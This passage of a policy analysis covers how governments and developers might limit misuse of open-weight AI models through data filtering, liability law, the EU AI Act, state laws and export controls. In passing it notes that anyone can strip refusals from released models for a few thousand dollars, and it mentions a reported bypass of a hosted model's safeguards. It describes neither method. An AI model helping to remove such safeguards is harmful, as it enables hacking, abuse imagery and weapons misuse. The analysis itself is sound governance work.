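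Developers can leave abusive and pornographic pictures out of an image model's training data, and should do so in any case. But Africa and colleagues note that fine-tuning can restore what this filtering removed. Because making a LoRA is so quick, restoring the ability to make sexual images is much easier than restoring knowledge of a science that fills thousands of papers. Filtering is therefore most promising against the rarest of the three kinds of misuse.

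Leaving dangerous biology papers out of a model's training data withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from would-be attackers. Hosted models could ease this problem, because a provider can give the missing papers to users it trusts.

### Old models and careless developers

Controls applied before release don't affect models that are already public. An offender can keep using an older, unfiltered model instead of a new, filtered one. Filtering a new model is therefore most valuable when it would otherwise have a capability that no downloadable model has yet.

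Existing models also influence release decisions, because developers often consider only how much risk their own model adds. Suppose each developer publishes a model 5% more capable than the best one available and considers the difference negligible. After ten such releases, the best available model is 63% more capable than at the start, although no single release looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

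Some developers hardly test or filter. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, had published its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. When developers do filter, outsiders often can't tell how well, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, developers seldom document how much data they removed.

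An offender needs only one suitable model. If nine of ten equally capable developers filter out knowledge of pathogens, he can download the tenth developer's model, which takes far less effort than finding a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. But if the best unfiltered model is a year behind the filtered ones, filtering still delays the most dangerous help by about a year.

Careful developers can also accidentally reintroduce material they removed from their training data. Thinking Machines used text generated by other companies' open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios. A developer that does this has to filter the generated text too, or its model may learn the removed material from it.

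Filtering the training data takes little computing power, but the developer also gains little from it. Most customers will never notice that a model lacks information about dangerous pathogens. Those who do are mainly biologists, who may choose a competitor's model because of it.

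## Can governments deter risky releases by developers?

Developers usually publish weights under their own names, so a government that objects to a release knows whom to hold responsible. This makes developers easier to deter than the people who misuse their models, provided that the developers operate where the government can punish them.

### Four developers inside the law and one outside

In Becker's terms, a developer publishes a model if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Punishment is uncertain even when the developer is known, because the authorities must bring a case and win it. Suppose they act on half of all unlawful releases and win 60% of those cases. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If a release is worth $20 million to the developer, a penalty above about $67 million should deter it. For a foreign developer with the same gain but a 1% chance of punishment,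 the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion, and a court might never collect it.

A law that stops most developers may still leave offenders with a model to download. Suppose five developers could each produce a model with a dangerous new ability, and a law forbids four of them from publishing it but doesn't cover the fifth. Each of the four would have an independent 50% chance of publishing within a year without the law, but none of them publishes with it in place.

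| Chance that the fifth developer publishes | Chance of at least one release, without the law | Chance with the law |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 10% | 94% | 10% |

The law prevents most releases if the fifth developer is reluctant to publish, but if that developer is certain to publish, the only effect is that the other four lose some business. Raising the penalty for the four changes nothing, since they already comply, so the government would do better to try to dissuade the fifth. If the fifth developer trails the others, the law can also delay the release, by up to four months if the gap is the one CAISI estimated for GLM-5.3.

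Governments have some leverage over developers abroad. A company that sells hosted access or wants foreign investors has something to lose in other countries. Its own government may also restrain it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China noted in a November 2026 report that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

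### When a victim sues the developer

Governments can also let victims seek compensation from developers. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Whether there is a duty depends partly on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen harm of that kind. A developer that has tested whether its model can help with hacking would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. One drawback is that careful testing creates evidence for a later lawsuit, which a careless rival avoids by not testing.

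The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A precaution is required when

B < P × L

where B is what it costs, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose filtering a model's training data costs $2 million and removes a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected saving is $10 million, so leaving the data unfiltered is negligent. If filtering removes only a 0.01% chance, the saving is $1 million and the developer may skip it. Nobody knows these probabilities for a new model, so a jury would have to rely on experts who disagree.

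Victims usually struggle most to connect the release to the harm, because a criminal acted in between. Courts have often held that a stranger's deliberate crime relieves the earlier party of responsibility, but they make an exception when the earlier conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries, for example, may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant. A victim of an uncensored variant could similarly argue that the developer should have guarded against criminal use. But unlike a landlord and tenant, a developer and victim usually have no relationship. The developer usually has none with the offender either, and American courts rarely require anyone to control strangers.

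The victim must also show that the developer's model made a difference. If the offender could have done the same with another model, the developer can argue that the harm would have happened anyway. If the offender's computer is never found, it may be impossible to prove which model was used. No court seems to have held a developer liable for a crime committed with downloaded weights.

### Negligence or strict liability

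Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm whether or not the developer was careless. Shavell and other economists have pointed out that this affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. For a developer, the choice of how much to undertake includes whether to publish a model at all.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $12 million and cause $50 million in expected harm. Filtering costs $2 million and cuts the expected harm to $20 million. Under negligence, the developer filters, owes no compensation, and publishes for a profit of $10 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $20 million in compensation even after filtering, so publishing would lose it $10 million and it keeps the weights private.

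Strict liability gives the better result if nobody else gains from the release, since the remaining harm exceeds the developer's profit. But people who download open weights usually pay nothing, so the developer's profit doesn't reflect what they gain. If clinics, programmers and researchers would gain $100 million from this model, the release would leave society $90 million better off, but strict liability would prevent it. This is less of a problem for a hosted provider, which charges for access and so collects part of what its users gain.

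Neither rule works well for the worst harms. A company worth $1 billion can pay at most 1% of the damage from a $100 billion epidemic. Requiring insurance would help only if an insurer were willing to cover so large a sum.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, so it should not apply to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people downloaded in August. EU countries have to write the directive into their own law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill five days before the new rules were due to start.

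A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

One rule in the directive is unusually favourable to victims of crime. When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because of the third party's role. An offender's crime would therefore not excuse a developer whose model was defective.

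The parties would then dispute when the defect arose. A developer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, so it could argue that the model refused harmful requests until somebody altered it. The victim could answer that the refusals were inadequate from the start because anyone can remove them for a few thousand dollars. The victim seems to have the better argument if the developer knew of a practical safeguard that would have lasted longer, such as filtering the training data.

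Victims can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A woman who develops depression because of a fake nude image of her might qualify. A pensioner who sends his savings to a swindler probably would not, because his loss is purely financial. Companies can't claim at all, even if ransomware destroys their records.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. The exemption is meant to protect research and innovation (Recital 14, as given in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Software supplied free of charge can still count as commercial. The IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that this is sometimes true of software supplied in exchange for personal data. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid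 service is therefore probably not exempt, while a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored variant probably is, although the hobbyist's version may be more dangerous.

It is also unclear whether weights alone count as software. Recital 13, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes information and "mere source code". A file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, so a developer could argue that the file is only information.

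The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to one AI product.

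### Duties before anyone is harmed

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to act before anyone is harmed. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

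The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to notify the Commission, test the models against simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless their models are in this category. Foreign developers have the same duties if they offer a model in the EU.

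A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. This could deter managers from approving dangerous releases, because they can't later say it was someone else's job.

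The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stanciuc mentions that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by AI agents. The Commission doesn't seem to have fined an open-weight developer yet.

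The EU AI Act does not require permission before release, and an order to withdraw a model comes too late to retrieve the copies, so the Commission has to influence the developer's decision in advance through the prospect of a fine. This largely fails to reach developers of image generators used for abusive pictures, because most of those models are far below the computing threshold. It also largely fails to reach people who alter existing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less.

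### Californian and New York law

California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent the model, or cheaply altered copies of it, from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't control what others did with their models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

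Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These rules cover open weights, but a company that follows its own framework and reports honestly may release any model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Trump administration opposes such state laws and has told the Justice Department to challenge some of them.

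### A letter that switched off two models

The United States took a much less targeted approach in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

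Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Huxiu's *Anthropic模型出口管制事件暴露美国技术管制根本性困境* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards.

The same letter would have achieved little against a model whose weights were already public, as GLM-5.2's were a day later. A government that wrongly restricts a hosted model can restore access, but it has no comparable way to undo a release of weights that it wrongly allowed. This is the best reason to review open releases more strictly in advance.

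In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to keep such a restriction in place while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That is plausible, although the new safeguards may also have satisfied the government.

### Where export controls can still work

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. They have worked far less well for digital goods than for physical ones, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). In the 1990s, for example, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, but the encryption program PGP still spread around the world.

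*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one because they are physical, few companies make them, and a developer needs thousands to train a leading model. Restricting them can delay a foreign developer or make it less capable, which in the example of the five developers means a longer delay. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that chip controls can slow China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

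Governments could also restrict transfers of unpublished weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of weights from models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the rule excluded published weights. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign laboratory but not to publish them online. The essay *The open-weight paradox* objects that this exclusion left most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

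Congress could require developers to get a licence before publishing model weights. Developers would probably challenge this as a limit on free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme. These protections would presumably include quick decisions and a right to appeal to a court.

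Even effective export controls would not cover most of the misuse that concerns the police. For example, they would not apply to an American who runs an American model to make sexual images of his neighbour, because he exports nothing. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, makes this objection and adds that developers would have to verify who their users were, which would end open access. It proposes judging each model separately. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that sweeping controls could also push developers to other countries and make it harder to track where models go.

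### What worries Washington about Chinese models

Much of the American debate is about Chinese open-weight models and mixes misuse with other concerns. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use (carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

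On the same day, the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They examined how American companies acquire Chinese models, how developers train them, and whether the United States offers a competitive alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announcement. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash estimated replacing one such model could take six months. Both companies said they had not paid the Chinese developers.

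The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

| Concern | Kind of concern | Would disclosure or a ban on business use help? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals remove refusals and use the model for hacking | Misuse | Hardly, since criminals wouldn't comply |
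| A model contains hidden flaws or political bias | Security | Yes, for companies that stop using it |
| Customer data reaches China | Security | Somewhat, but running the model on US servers already reduces this risk |
| Companies come to depend on cheap Chinese models | Trade and security | Yes, if good alternatives exist |
| Chinese developers copy American models' abilities | Trade | Only by reducing the developers' influence or future income |

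As evidence of misuse, the committees report that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers hosted access, so the attacker may not have run a private copy. Either way, telling Airbnb to name the model behind its chatbot would not have protected the banks.

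Replacing Chinese open-weight models with American ones wouldn't reduce misuse by itself, because offenders can strip the refusals from either. An American programme would help only if its developers tested and filtered their models more carefully, and if offenders had no equally capable Chinese model to use instead.

### Three positions on restricting releases

People who favour restriction emphasise that a release can't be undone. In their view, a government that waits for proof of a catastrophe will act too late, and even a small chance of mass death can outweigh large everyday benefits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in a passage that CSET quotes, argues that for some highly capable models "open-sourcing may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". This argument applies only to some future models and doesn't require banning the translation systems and small assistants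 that most people download.

Supporters of tiered release want a model's tested risk to determine how openly its developer may share it. Özcan and colleagues propose basing openness on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. A piece in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also denied wanting a ban and supports mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

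Opponents argue that restricting open models would sacrifice real benefits without removing the danger. Most governments, universities and small companies can't train a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on hosted ones. An article in Just Security predicts that these users will turn to Chinese models if American developers stop publishing theirs. The United States would then lose influence over the safety of the world's common models. Restrictions could also leave a few large companies in control of who may use AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Some of them profit from open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

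Enforcement is another difficulty. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology. Enforcing a ban on possessing weights would require searching private computers, and offenders would rarely be caught, as with other laws against private conduct. A ban on publishing weights is more practical because it applies to a few visible companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes dropping ineffective export controls and focusing on the companies that provide access to models, but this would not reach people who run models themselves.

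### Testing the case for each kind of misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) recommends assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. An assessor identifies a specific threat, measures the risk and the defences without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions.

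A laboratory test measures only part of an open model's effect on crime. Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 1,000 times a year and succeed 2% of the time, or 20 times. If a new open model raises the success rate to 3% and attempts stay the same, it adds ten successful attacks. If the model also makes attacking so easy that attempts rise to 1,500, there are 45 successes, 25 more than before. If defenders then use the same model to halve the new success rate, successes fall to about 22, hardly more than the original 20.

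Assessors also need a fixed baseline, so that small increases in risk over many releases don't go unnoticed. They should compare the open model with the safeguarded hosted models an offender could otherwise use.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell argue that restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They warn that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

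Help with mass-casualty weapons comes closest to meeting these conditions. The harm could be enormous, gaps in DNA screening remain, and a government could require developers to test for a few dangerous abilities and filter the relevant biology out of training data. The marginal risk of releasing a model openly is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence to establish it in 2024, but models have improved greatly since then. A sensible rule would let developers publish models that add little to what is already available and restrict those that clearly give beginners new abilities.

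The case for restricting releases is weaker for hacking, because a restriction would also take away skills that defenders use. A short delay before release suits hacking better than a permanent ban. The case is weaker still for fraud, because fraud doesn't depend on a distinct ability that could be restricted and banks can block many payments.

For sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues found clearer evidence that open models add risk. Other measures also fail to reach people who keep the images at home. But restricting the next large language model would do almost nothing for victims, because offenders use small image generators they already have. A targeted rule would apply to developers of new image generators and to people who publish add-ons made for abuse.
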